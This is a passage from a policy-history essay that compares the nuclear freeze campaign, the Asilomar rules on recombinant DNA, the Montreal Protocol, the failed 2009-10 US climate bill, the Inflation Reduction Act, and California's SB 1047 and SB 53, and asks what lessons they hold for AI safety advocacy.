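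The freeze campaign of the early 1980s had far more popular support than the opponents of Safeguard. Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, proposed in 1980 that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. On 12 June 1982, up to a million people rallied for disarmament in New York. That November, voters approved a freeze in eight of the nine states where it was on the ballot.

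The freeze campaign also won a contested vote in Congress. In August 1982 the House voted 204 to 202 to replace a freeze resolution with an alternative that President Reagan supported. Democrats gained 26 seats in the midterm elections, and on 4 May 1983 the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149. A recession explains much of the Democratic gain, so the larger majority can't be credited entirely to the freeze campaign.

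The resolution was not binding, and opponents had weakened it with amendments, including one that would have ended the freeze if the two sides did not soon agree on reductions. Three weeks later the House approved money for the MX, a new nuclear missile, with the votes of some members who had just supported the freeze. In October the Senate voted 58 to 40 to set the resolution aside. House members could please the campaign's supporters without giving up any weapons, whereas the senators of 1969 had been voting on whether to fund a system. The simple demand that had helped the campaign grow quickly also made it easy for politicians to support it publicly without changing policy.

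The campaign probably had more effect on Reagan before the House vote than after it. In March 1982 Vermont town meetings endorsed the freeze, and Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced it in Congress. In April Reagan began saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In May he proposed talks on reducing long-range missiles, and the talks opened in June. Knopf argues that the protests helped persuade him to negotiate. Wittner, in *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003), goes further and presents the movement as a major reason for Reagan's change of course. Wittner cites Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, who recalled that the administration had seen the freeze as a threat to its weapons programme in Congress and possibly to Reagan's re-election.

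McFarlane's testimony is good evidence that officials worried about the campaign, but starting talks did not guarantee an agreement. The Soviet delegation walked out of the talks in late 1983. Reagan's admirers credit his military build-up with bringing it back, and he had privately disliked nuclear weapons for many years. In March 1983 he answered his critics by proposing the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile-defence programme that most freeze supporters opposed.

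The 1984 election makes it harder to argue that Reagan pursued arms control because he feared the voters. Walter Mondale, the Democratic candidate, supported the freeze and lost 49 states. Reagan could not run again, yet in December 1987 he signed a treaty eliminating a whole class of nuclear missiles. The biggest change in between was in Moscow, where Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985. He listened to Soviet scientists who had spent years discussing arms control with Western colleagues, and Evangelista gives them part of the credit for his decision to stop nuclear testing that summer.

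## Genetic engineering and the ozone layer: agreements led by experts

The safety rules that biologists wrote for genetic engineering in 1975 and the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer each involved a political fight. After writing their rules, the biologists fought to keep stricter ones from replacing them. The ozone treaty came nine years after campaigners won a public fight over spray cans. People who think AI safety can gain influence without political fights often cite these two agreements because experts led them. They look like clearer examples of experts succeeding on their own than some nuclear talks, which scientists guided while protesters pressed governments.

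### The pause and the Asilomar meeting

Recombinant DNA combines genes from different organisms. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was preparing to join bacterial genes to those of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, phoned to warn him that the combined DNA might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg postponed the riskiest part of the work. By 1973 other researchers had found a much easier way to join genes, and biologists at a conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers.

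The academy turned to Berg, and in July 1974 he, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the second would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to write guidelines. They could not enforce the pause, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed it.

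About 150 scientists from 13 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume the work. Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* how close the meeting came to breaking down. James Watson, who had signed the call for a pause, now wanted to end it without strict rules. On the third evening, lawyers told the scientists that they could face lawsuits and that even the secretary of labor might set their rules. The organisers spent the night writing a statement that allowed most work to resume, with stricter safeguards for experiments that seemed more dangerous. Only four or five people voted against it. An NIH committee adopted it as interim rules the next day.

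The biologists had changed government policy without first winning a political fight, which is good evidence against the strict version of the claim. But we can't use Asilomar to test the conditional version, because the people who voted no were colleagues with objections, and no company or campaign had organised to stop the rules. Berg had also chosen whom to invite. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, sent an open letter demanding public participation, but the meeting never formally discussed it.

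### Cambridge and Congress

The NIH published full guidelines on 23 June 1976. They ranked laboratories from P1, which needed only ordinary good practice, to P4, which needed airlocks and protective clothing. Riskier experiments also required weakened bacteria. For one grade of these bacteria, only about one in 100 million was supposed to survive outside the laboratory.

On the same day, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, opened hearings on a P3 laboratory that Harvard wanted to build. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who often picked fights with the university, asked whether such work would be safer in an isolated place than in one of the country's most densely populated cities. One protester's sign read "No recombination without representation!", as the historian Luis Campos recalls in Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI*.

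On 7 July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium, which it later extended. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, says the moratorium covered all recombinant DNA work. Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, written soon after the vote, says it covered only experiments that needed P3 or P4 laboratories, which is probably right. The council also appointed a review board that included clerical workers, physicians and neighbourhood leaders. The board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with some extra precautions, and the council wrote this into law in February 1977. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reported that the vote was unanimous because Vellucci gave up on a ban and voted for the ordinance.

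Members of Congress wanted binding rules too. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* counts at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have created a commission to license laboratories, with inspectors and fines of up to $10,000 a day for each violation, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. A more modest House bill would have extended the NIH's safety requirements to private research for two years, as the congressional aide Burke Zimmerman explained in *The Recombinant DNA Act*.

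Some of the scientists who had asked for caution now lobbied against stricter laws. Norton Zinder, who had signed the 1974 letter, helped persuade New York's governor to veto a restrictive state bill in 1977, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015). The universities were willing to accept a federal law if it overrode local rules like those in Cambridge, but Kennedy wanted cities to be free to set stricter rules. Chira reported in *Red Tape and DNA* (1978) that Harvard and two other universities had formed a group called Friends of DNA, which hired a lobbyist and sent a monthly newsletter to about 75 universities. Harvard withdrew its support for the House bill when an amendment weakened the override.

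None of the federal bills became law. The lobbying probably helped to defeat them, but Xconomy also attributes their defeat to animosity between two House chairmen. By 1977 scientists had concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become dangerous. The universities were also defending existing policy, which is easier than changing it in a divided Congress.

In 1974 the biologists resembled AI safety advocates, because they were asking their field to slow down. By 1977 they were more like AI companies that want one national standard instead of stricter local ones. They had persuaded the government to adopt their rules and then helped to stop it from adopting other people's. Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that Asilomar's legacy is this approach to scientific self-regulation, rather than any particular rule. Most AI safety groups can't take this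 approach, because other people build the systems they worry about.

### Why the laboratories obeyed

The voluntary rules worked mainly because the government paid for the research. LeRoy Walters, in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, lists this first among the reasons they succeeded. The NIH and the National Science Foundation provided most of the money, which went to a fairly small community of university researchers. Anyone who broke the rules could lose their grants. When Martin Cline of UCLA used recombinant DNA on two patients without permission in 1980, the NIH penalised him through his existing grants and limited his chances of getting new ones for three years.

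*Regulation of Biotechnology Products* notes that the NIH never had authority over most commercial biotechnology firms and that Congress did not pass the bills that would have bound them, although the National Library of Medicine states that other federal agencies compelled private laboratories to comply. Some firms, including Genentech, submitted their plans voluntarily. The gap in authority hardly mattered in 1976, when few companies used the technique, but Scheffler estimates that commercial work soon accounted for at least 95% of its use.

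In Cambridge, companies had to obey the rules because the city had made them law. In 1982 a technician at Biogen, a biotechnology firm, poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink while the firm was negotiating with the city over a new plant. Biogen's president ended up taking water samples from the sewers and answering officials' questions. By 2024 ninety communities around Boston had passed their own rules. Scheffler argues that these rules helped the industry grow because investors could see what a town would allow. The critics' narrow win in 1976 fell far short of the ban Vellucci wanted, but it led to binding rules for companies, which the Asilomar agreement had not.

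It also helped that the danger turned out to be small. The NIH relaxed its guidelines in 1979, and Berg (1995) reported that millions of experiments had caused no documented harm to public health. Scientists had little reason to resist rules that kept getting looser. If the early experiments had gone badly, the NIH would have had to tighten them just as companies were starting to invest in the field.

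### The fight over spray cans

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were destroying the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. Manufacturers used these gases in spray cans, refrigerators and foam because they were stable and did not burn. Molina and Rowland argued that this stability let the gases drift to the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. Each chlorine atom could destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

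CFC producers and aerosol companies organised to fight the hypothesis. DuPont, the largest producer, ran newspaper advertisements in 1975 defending its products, but it promised to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed that they endangered health. Many consumers stopped buying the sprays without waiting for that evidence. Johnson Wax, the country's fifth-largest maker of aerosol cans, announced that year that it would stop using CFCs. Oregon banned CFC sprays, and a federal ban on most of them took effect in October 1978, according to NJIT's *Stratospheric Ozone Layer Depletion*. Sprays were the largest American use of CFCs but also the easiest to give up, because pumps and cheaper propellants worked about as well.

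The ban was a contested win, but it didn't make politicians more willing to act on other uses of CFCs. Many Americans thought it had solved the problem, much as the test ban of 1963 had eased fears about fallout. In 1980 hundreds of companies formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to resist further rules, and the Reagan administration dropped a plan to limit CFC production. DuPont cut back its research on substitutes. By 1984 world CFC production was higher than before the ban.

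The fight did produce a useful law, a 1977 amendment to the Clean Air Act that required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate any substance it could reasonably expect to harm the stratosphere. In 1984 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the agency for failing to do so, and the settlement gave the EPA a 1987 deadline. American manufacturers now faced possible new national rules that would not apply to their foreign competitors.

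### DuPont and the Montreal Protocol

Governments had been discussing CFCs since 1977, but each side kept proposing measures that would mainly burden the other. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted a worldwide ban on CFC sprays, which most of them had already banned at home. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, and its own factories had capacity to spare. In March 1985 the two sides signed a convention in Vienna that required research and cooperation but no cuts. Two months later British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, which nobody had predicted.

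In September 1986 the industry alliance and DuPont announced they would support international limits on the growth of CFCs. DuPont said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. The substitutes would cost more, so customers had no reason to buy them while ordinary CFCs were legal. A treaty would create that market and apply to DuPont's European rivals too.

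The fight continued after the industry changed its position. DuPont had not agreed to deep cuts, and some members of the Reagan administration tried to weaken the American position in the spring of 1987. The Senate voted 80–2 that June to urge Reagan to hold firm, and he did. On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed industrial countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s.

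By the time the Senate approved the treaty 83–0 on 14 March 1988, the main American CFC producers had accepted international limits, so senators could vote yes without defying them. The vote therefore doesn't prove that ozone was never a partisan fight, although people sometimes cite it as proof. Earlier that month, DuPont's chairman had told three senators that the evidence did not justify a dramatic cut in production. The day after the vote, an international panel of scientists reported that ozone had already declined over the northern hemisphere. On 24 March, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

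The agreement lasted and became stricter. In 1990, governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely and help poorer countries pay for the change. In *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path to Recovery*, Andersen, Rockström and colleagues (2025) call the ozone layer the only planetary system that people have endangered and then begun to restore. They credit a combination of scientists, consumer boycotts, public policy and new technology.

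### How much of the treaty the experts explain

Haas applied his theory of epistemic communities to ozone in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992). He argues that a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials gathered the evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and helped them work out their policies. Some members persuaded individual decision-makers, while others held posts that let them shape decisions directly. Influence through such posts resembles the research-and-policy model in AI safety.

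In *Ozone Discourses*, Litfin agrees with Haas that experts without the usual political resources mattered a great deal, but pays more attention to how people selected and framed the science while they bargained. In 1987 scientists had not yet proved what caused the Antarctic hole, and negotiators formally set it aside, but the hole still made the case for precaution more persuasive. A review in India Environment Portal, *Science backs the politically correct*, concludes from the book that Haas's approach gives only a partial picture.

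Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, gives more weight to industry's options. He accepts that regulation pushed companies to innovate, but argues that because the problem had a mainly technical solution, the companies able to supply it had a central role. Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, stresses authoritative scientific assessments and a treaty that governments could revise as they learned more. After 1989, panels that included industry's own engineers advised governments on which uses of CFCs could be eliminated and how soon. Companies had usually known more than regulators about what was feasible, and the panels made that knowledge available to negotiators.

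The dates suggest that expert agreement alone was not enough. Rowland and Molina's basic argument had been available since 1974, but for much of the next decade it led to little change beyond spray cans. Between 1984 and 1986, the growth of CFC production, the Antarctic discovery and the EPA's legal deadline gave companies new reasons to accept limits. Two of those reasons came from science or depended on it, but the deadline came from a law Congress had passed during the aerosol fight. The ozone case therefore gives some support to the view that political wins help, but it fits the electoral threat explanation badly because the earlier win worked through a court case rather than fear of voters.

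### What frontier AI has in common with these cases

Expert agreement achieved the most where few organisations had to comply, compliance cost them little, they had an acceptable substitute, and outsiders could check what they did. In 2026, frontier AI meets some of these conditions better than others.

| Condition | Recombinant DNA, 1975 | CFCs, 1987 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to comply | University laboratories with federal grants | A small number of chemical producers | A few leading companies, mostly American and Chinese |
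| Commercial stakes | Very little revenue so far | About 2% of DuPont's sales | The main business of several developers |
| Substitutes | Weakened bacteria | Other chemicals, at a higher price | Nothing that does the same work |
| Monitoring | Grants and safety committees | Production and trade records | Large data centres are visible, but a model's abilities are not |

The most encouraging similarity is that AI, like the production of ozone-depleting chemicals, has only a small number of leading companies. But DuPont's American and European rivals operated under governments that were willing to bargain with each other, whereas an AI agreement would have to include the United States and China. Some developers also publish their models for anyone to download, so the number of organisations that would have to comply can grow quickly.

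AI differs most from these cases in its commercial stakes. DuPont could give up CFCs and remain a large chemical company, and it expected to sell the replacements. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on selling access to the kind of system a strict agreement would limit. Governments also lack the power over AI companies that the NIH had over its grant holders, because private investors fund most frontier AI.

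Whether companies have a substitute depends on the rule. A company that has to test a model or add safeguards can still sell it, just as a biologist could still do most experiments with weakened bacteria. Expert advice may be enough to secure such rules. A limit on model capabilities leaves companies with nothing equivalent to sell, so they have much more reason to organise against it.

Inspectors could track the large numbers of specialised chips and the great deal of electricity needed to train a frontier model, much as governments tracked CFC production. But a tonne of CFCs does roughly predictable damage, while two models trained with the same computing power can differ greatly in what they can do. Inspectors would have to test the models themselves, including unreleased ones that companies use internally, which would require the companies' cooperation or a law that compels it.

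## The failed United States climate bill of 2009–2010

Carbon dioxide is much harder to limit than CFCs, because nearly every household and company burns fossil fuels or buys electricity made from them. After Democrats won the presidency and large majorities in Congress in 2008, several big environmental groups thought they could limit emissions by first winning the support of large companies. The groups had expert staff, plenty of money and allies in business, but few organised voters. Their bill passed the House of Representatives but never came to a vote in the Senate.

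### A deal with large companies

Under cap and trade, the government limits total emissions and requires companies to hold a permit for every tonne they emit. Companies that can cut emissions at low cost sell their spare permits to others, and the government lowers the limit over time.

In 1990, with a Republican president's support, Congress had created a similar scheme for the pollution that causes acid rain, and the scheme cut emissions at a lower cost than expected. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) had backed it and wanted to repeat the success. In January 2007, EDF and other environmental groups joined more than two dozen chief executives in launching the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP).

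In *Naming the Problem*, the political scientist Skocpol (2013) reconstructs the partnership's reasoning. Democrats from coal and oil states would vote against any cap, so a bill would need some Republican votes. USCAP's members assumed that Republicans listened to business, and that companies that had helped write the terms would bring those votes. The members spent two years negotiating and published their plan on 15 January 2009, days before Barack Obama took office.

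The deal constrained the environmental groups more than the companies. A company could bargain for good terms inside USCAP while its trade association lobbied against the bill. The environmental groups could not oppose the deal without destroying it, so they kept making concessions, such as free permits for polluters. Insider bargaining, like a public fight, can leave a group with less freedom to bargain.

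### The House vote and the Senate's retreat

Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, in which a minority blocks a bill by refusing to end debate. Budget reconciliation, a procedure for tax and spending bills, needs only a simple majority. On 1 April 2009 senators voted 67 to 31 to bar its use for cap and trade. Grist (2009), an environmental news site, reported that 26 Democrats voted for the ban.

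The House passed its bill, Waxman-Markey, by 219 to 212 on 26 June 2009. It would have cut emissions to 17% below 2005 levels by 2020 and 83% below by 2050, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Climate Change and Clean Energy*. Eight Republicans voted for it, enough to decide the result, and 44 Democrats voted against it. Inside Climate News' *U.S. Climate Bill Squeaks Through the House* (2009) attributes most of the Democratic opposition to worries about farming and states that relied on coal.

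This contested win didn't give the bill's supporters more influence over the Senate. During the summer recess, Tea Party protesters confronted House Democrats at public meetings. Opponents ran advertisements attacking "cap and tax" and claiming that it could cost families up to $3,100 a year. Many people knew too little to answer that claim, since only 24% of respondents to a May 2009 poll said they understood what cap and trade meant.

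Harry Reid, the Senate Democratic leader, gave up on the bill on 22 July 2010. "We don't have one Republican vote," said its lead sponsor, John Kerry, in the Associated Press' *Senate Dems abandon comprehensive energy bill* (2010). *What Now?* (Kloor, 2010) quotes a New York Times report that Reid also lacked support among Democrats from coal and manufacturing states. According to Coal Age, White House officials complained that environmental groups had spent $100 million without delivering "a single Republican".

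### The comparison with health reform

Skocpol wrote her study at the request of the Rockefeller Family Fund, a charitable foundation. She compares the climate campaign with the campaign for the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law that the same Congress passed in March 2010. Both bills were long and complicated, made concessions to industry, and faced Tea Party protests. They also lost a vital Senate vote when the Republican Scott Brown won a special election in Massachusetts in January 2010.

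She gives part of the credit for the health law to Health Care for America Now (HCAN), a coalition of unions, consumer groups and community organisations. HCAN raised $47 million and started organising in 2008, before Obama's election, mostly by linking groups that already existed in dozens of states. It attacked private insurers and demanded a government-run insurance plan, but otherwise accepted the Democrats' approach. When that plan became impossible to pass, HCAN dropped the demand and kept pressing Democrats to vote for the rest of the bill.

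The climate campaign had more money but spent much of it on advertising. Al Gore's Alliance for Climate Protection had about $80–100 million a year. Clean Energy Works spent about $50 million on advertising and placed about 200 organisers in 28 states, but it started only after the House vote. The advertisements promised "green jobs" without explaining what the bill would do for a family. Environmental groups further to the left mostly disliked the bill and didn't push for it. After Brown's victory, HCAN could get voters to press Democrats in their own districts, but the climate campaign had no comparable network.

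This comparison supports organising, but it doesn't show that advocates need an earlier victory. HCAN was a new coalition, and health reformers had learned from their defeat in 1993–94. The climate campaigners were building on an earlier success, the acid rain law, which led them to expect Republican help they didn't get.

### Republican voters and Republican legislators

Skocpol also argues that Republican legislators had moved much further from environmentalism than their voters had. The League of Conservation Voters scores members of Congress from 0 to 100 on environmental votes, and the gap between the average Democratic and Republican scores grew from 29 points in 1990 to 73.5 in 2010. When Gallup asked voters whether the government spent too little on protecting the environment, the gap between Democrats and Republicans stayed between 10 and 15 percentage points from the mid-1990s to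 2006.

If she is right, USCAP was appealing to the wrong people. Neither companies nor favourable national polls could protect a Republican from conservative donors and activists who were ready to back a challenger in the next primary.

The figures are weaker evidence than they look, because a general question about spending is not comparable with votes on particular bills, and the Gallup series ended three years before Waxman-Markey. Skocpol herself finds that Republican voters became much more sceptical about global warming from 2007, when Fox News began presenting climate science as a hoax, so by 2009 Republican senators may have been closer to their voters than the long-term comparison suggests.

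The bill's opponents, unlike its supporters, could threaten legislators with electoral defeat. In May and June 2010, conservative activists unseated Senator Bob Bennett of Utah and Representative Bob Inglis of South Carolina, though not only over climate. John McCain, who had sponsored cap-and-trade bills in 2003 and 2005, faced a conservative challenger that year and did not help the new bill. Mike Castle of Delaware, who had voted for Waxman-Markey, lost a Senate primary in September. His defeat came too late to explain Reid's decision to drop the bill, but it gave other Republicans a reason to avoid the issue.

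Skocpol's remedy was a broad movement with local roots and a simpler bill that returned most of the money from permits to households. According to Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation* (2013), she said at a symposium on her report that the left had nothing comparable to the Tea Party's more than 950 local groups.

### Whether the bill was a near miss

The journalist David Roberts, one of the critics who replied to Skocpol in Grist, agreed with her about the Republican Party and about the weakness of broad but shallow public support. But he thought the bill would have passed if there had been no Senate filibuster or if the recession had come at another time, and that people would then have praised USCAP's strategy.

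Roberts also rejected the comparison with health reform. He pointed out in Grist that HCAN did not win over a single Republican. It only had to keep the support of Democrats who already wanted a health law, when the party briefly held 60 Senate seats. Democrats from coal and oil states did not want a cap on carbon, and changing their minds would have taken a far larger movement. This objection is strong because Skocpol cannot separate HCAN's effect from the party's existing agreement on health. Soon after the climate bill collapsed, Roberts (2010) had written in *Is Cap and Trade To Blame* that public pressure would require "a credible electoral threat in Nebraska and West Virginia", which he thought campaigners had little chance of creating.

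Joe Romm, a climate blogger, blamed President Obama more than the environmental groups. He told Grist readers that the biggest mistake was failing to secure the reconciliation route, which would have avoided the Senate's 60-vote requirement. He cited an account of a March 2009 meeting at which Reid said he might use reconciliation. Fred Krupp of EDF and Jim Rogers, the head of the power company Duke Energy, argued against it. If the account is accurate, Rogers, a business ally who was meant to help find votes, wanted to keep the 60-vote requirement as insurance that the bill would meet his terms.

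Skocpol replied in Grist that nobody had shown that 51 senators would have supported the bill, and she pointed to the April 2009 vote to ban the use of reconciliation. That vote is good evidence that the bill was not a near miss, because only 31 senators opposed the ban, almost 20 short of a majority. Some senators may have supported a cap but disliked using reconciliation to pass it, though Reid's later trouble with his own party suggests that there weren't enough of them to make up the difference.

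The recession doesn't explain the failure by itself either. During the slump, the House passed the climate bill and Congress passed the health law. Public concern about global warming had begun to fall in mid-2007, before the recession started.

Eric Pooley, who had written a book about the campaign and then joined EDF, defended USCAP in Grist. He called it the biggest reason the bill passed the House and said the campaign to build public support had failed because it had too little time. The eight Republican votes give his view some support. But even by his account, insider bargaining was not enough once the oil industry and the Tea Party joined the fight in the summer of 2009.

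The bill's failure therefore fits the conditional version of the claim, but it is weak evidence for that version because the 60-vote requirement and the coal-state Democrats could have defeated even a movement that had already won several victories.

### The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022

Congress passed a major climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act, in August 2022. It offered tax credits for clean energy instead of capping emissions, and congressional budget staff expected its climate measures to cost about $370 billion over ten years. No Republican voted for it. Activists had spent much of the previous decade building a larger and more confrontational movement, but several other things had also changed.

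| | Climate bill, 2009–10 | Health law, 2010 | Climate law, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main method | A cap on emissions | Insurance rules and subsidies | Tax credits |
| Senate votes needed | 60 | 60, then a simple majority for final changes | A simple majority |
| Republican support in the Senate | None by July 2010 | None | None |
| Result | No Senate vote | Became law | Became law, cut back in 2025 |

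The Nation's *We Can Thank Green New Dealers for the Inflation Reduction Act* credits the law to activists who campaigned for a Green New Deal, a programme of public investment in clean energy and jobs. It argues that they made such investment something Democrats had to pass. Citizens' Climate Lobby, which organises volunteers to lobby Congress, also attributes the law mostly to grassroots pressure, though it accepts that reconciliation was essential and that tax credits are easier to sell than penalties.

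Trembath, in *Stop Trying to Make “IRA 2.0” Happen*, calls this a myth. Democrats needed every one of their votes in the Senate, including that of Joe Manchin of West Virginia. Progressives pressed him for months to accept a package of about $3.5 trillion. He refused, then released the text of the smaller bill that became law. Trembath attributes the law to an unusual willingness to spend after the pandemic and to years of work on tax credits by policy advocates and legislators. He has a stake in the argument too, since he was writing in the journal of the Breakthrough Institute, which had long favoured investment in technology over a cap.

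Public organising probably helped to put climate at the centre of the Democrats' plans, which is consistent with Amenta and colleagues' finding that protest works best at getting an issue onto the agenda. Organising explains much less about the final vote. Nobody had created the electoral threat in West Virginia that Roberts thought necessary, and Manchin voted for a bill he had shaped himself. Democrats had to win control of Congress and the presidency to pass the law, but climate campaigners did not first have to show that they could defeat a senator like him.

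### The cuts of 2025

The law gave companies and workers in Republican districts a reason to defend it. About 85% of the private investment it encouraged went to those districts, according to a research group cited by Reuters reporter Volcovici. *Green Subsidies and Local Transitions* (2026) found that "energy communities", places that qualified for extra credits under the law, had 33% more renewable investment than comparison counties. The law also seems to have changed some voters' minds. The paper found that support for renewable energy policies rose more in areas that gained more investment and production, especially among Republicans.

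These benefits gave the law some defenders when Republicans took control of Congress and the presidency in 2025. In March, 21 House Republicans signed a letter supporting the credits and warned that they might oppose their party's budget bill if it removed them, according to a Politico report reproduced in Climate Power's *ICYMI*. The threat looked serious because Republicans had a tiny majority. In May, the House passed the bill by one vote, with deep cuts to the credits. CleanTechnica (2025), a trade site that supports clean energy, complained that the letter's signatories had voted for the bill.

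In June, 13 House Republicans asked the Senate for gentler cuts. Their letter, included in *Kiggans Continues to Fight for Smart Energy Policy in Reconciliation* from Rep. Jen Kiggans' office, said they were proud to have prevented a full repeal. According to ESG Dive, the letter also mentioned more than $14 billion in clean energy projects that companies had cancelled that year.

The credits' defenders may have saved part of the law, but the Senate made at least one cut that the House had not. It set an end date of 30 June 2026 for a tax deduction for energy-efficient buildings, as the Sustainable Energy and Environment Coalition (2026), a group of House Democrats, notes in a letter. The group wanted Congress to extend the deduction, and a bill by the Republican Brian Fitzpatrick would do so.

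The Republicans who signed the letters wanted to keep the credits, but they evidently wanted their party's tax and spending bill more. They did not carry out their March threat to possibly oppose the bill, so their leaders had little reason to make further concessions. Trembath adds that most of the public did not know the law existed, and that repealing clean energy subsidies became a major Republican aim only after Democrats passed the law on their own. A statute was still harder to undo than Biden's executive order on AI, which his successor could rescind with a signature.

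Compensation seems to have protected Britain's abolition of slavery better than it would have protected the climate bill, because Parliament was unlikely to take back money it had already paid slaveholders. The bill promised American energy companies credits for years to come, and a new majority in Congress could have canceled any they had not yet received.

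## State AI safety laws in California and New York

Backers of AI safety rules in California lost in September 2024 but got a much weaker law a year later, whereas backers of the failed climate bill waited twelve years for a major law. New York then passed a law that ended up close to California's. Organised opponents fought the advocates in both states, so these laws can test the conditional version of the claim.

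### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in 2024. Its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, a progressive group that wanted a public computing cluster for researchers. According to The Verge's *California governor vetoes major AI safety bill*, the bill covered models that cost at least $100 million to train or at least $10 million to fine-tune from an existing model.

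The vetoed bill, as the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) summarises it, would have required developers to adopt a safety protocol and build in a way to shut a model down before they trained it. They would also have had to assess the model's risks and submit to outside audits, and they could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. A new Board of Frontier Models would have overseen these requirements. The attorney general could have held developers liable if models they directly controlled caused harm or imminent threats to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

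OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that eight members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom calling the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical". Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that the shutdown requirement would wreck open-source AI, because developers cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded. That objection was weak against the final version, which applied the requirement only to models under the developer's direct control.

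The bill's supporters included Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and Anthropic gave it qualified support after Wiener amended it. Californians favoured it by 62% to 25% in a poll whose wording both sides helped write.

The Senate passed an early version by 32 to 1 in May 2024, according to California Compute, a website that supported the bill. The final version passed the Senate by 29 to 9 and the Assembly by 49 to 15. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly, and California's legislature had not overridden a governor in more than forty years.

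### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and accepted that the state might have to act without Congress. But he objected to using cost and size to decide which models to regulate. He argued that a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give people "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing.

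Many supporters of the bill didn't believe Newsom. Wiener had limited it to the largest models to reassure small companies, and hardly anyone in the dispute wanted it to cover more models. Supporters suspected that Newsom had listened to rich technology investors who were his political allies. That is plausible, but it is based on who his allies were rather than on direct evidence of his reasons.

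In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's three sponsors called the veto a setback but said the bill had brought AI safety to the forefront of a national movement. They had reason to put it that way after losing. They had won over most legislators and, it seems, most voters, but they could not threaten Newsom with defeat in the next governor's race because term limits barred him from running. Their best leverage was his own veto message, in which he wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted", because it would have made a second veto harder to explain.

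### An expert report and a second bill

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that a group of experts would advise him on rules for frontier AI. Li, who had opposed SB 1047, led the group with the computer scientist Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge who ran the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. Their final report, published in June 2025, endorsed no particular bill but recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies disclose how they manage risks and the government gains ways to check those disclosures.

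Wiener already had a narrower bill, SB 53, moving through the legislature. In July he added disclosure duties based on the report, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The Senate had passed SB 53 by 37 to 0 in May, before he added those duties, so that vote isn't evidence that every senator supported them. The Assembly passed the later text by 45 to 7 in September, which is better evidence of support for the duties.

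By then 48 organisations had registered support, including the state's labour federation, the California Democratic Party and the University of California. The eight registered opponents were all business associations. Anthropic supported the bill, and OpenAI opposed it.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists thirteen ways in which legislators had narrowed SB 53 "to address opposition concerns". They include these changes:

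- Independent audits, due to start in 2030, disappeared from the bill.
- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- The annual revenue that makes a company a "large" developer rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- The attorney general lost the power to update which developers the law covers, and a state department can now only recommend changes to the legislature.
- Developers had to report some kinds of incident only if they caused actual harm.
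- Developers could send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, instead of publishing them.

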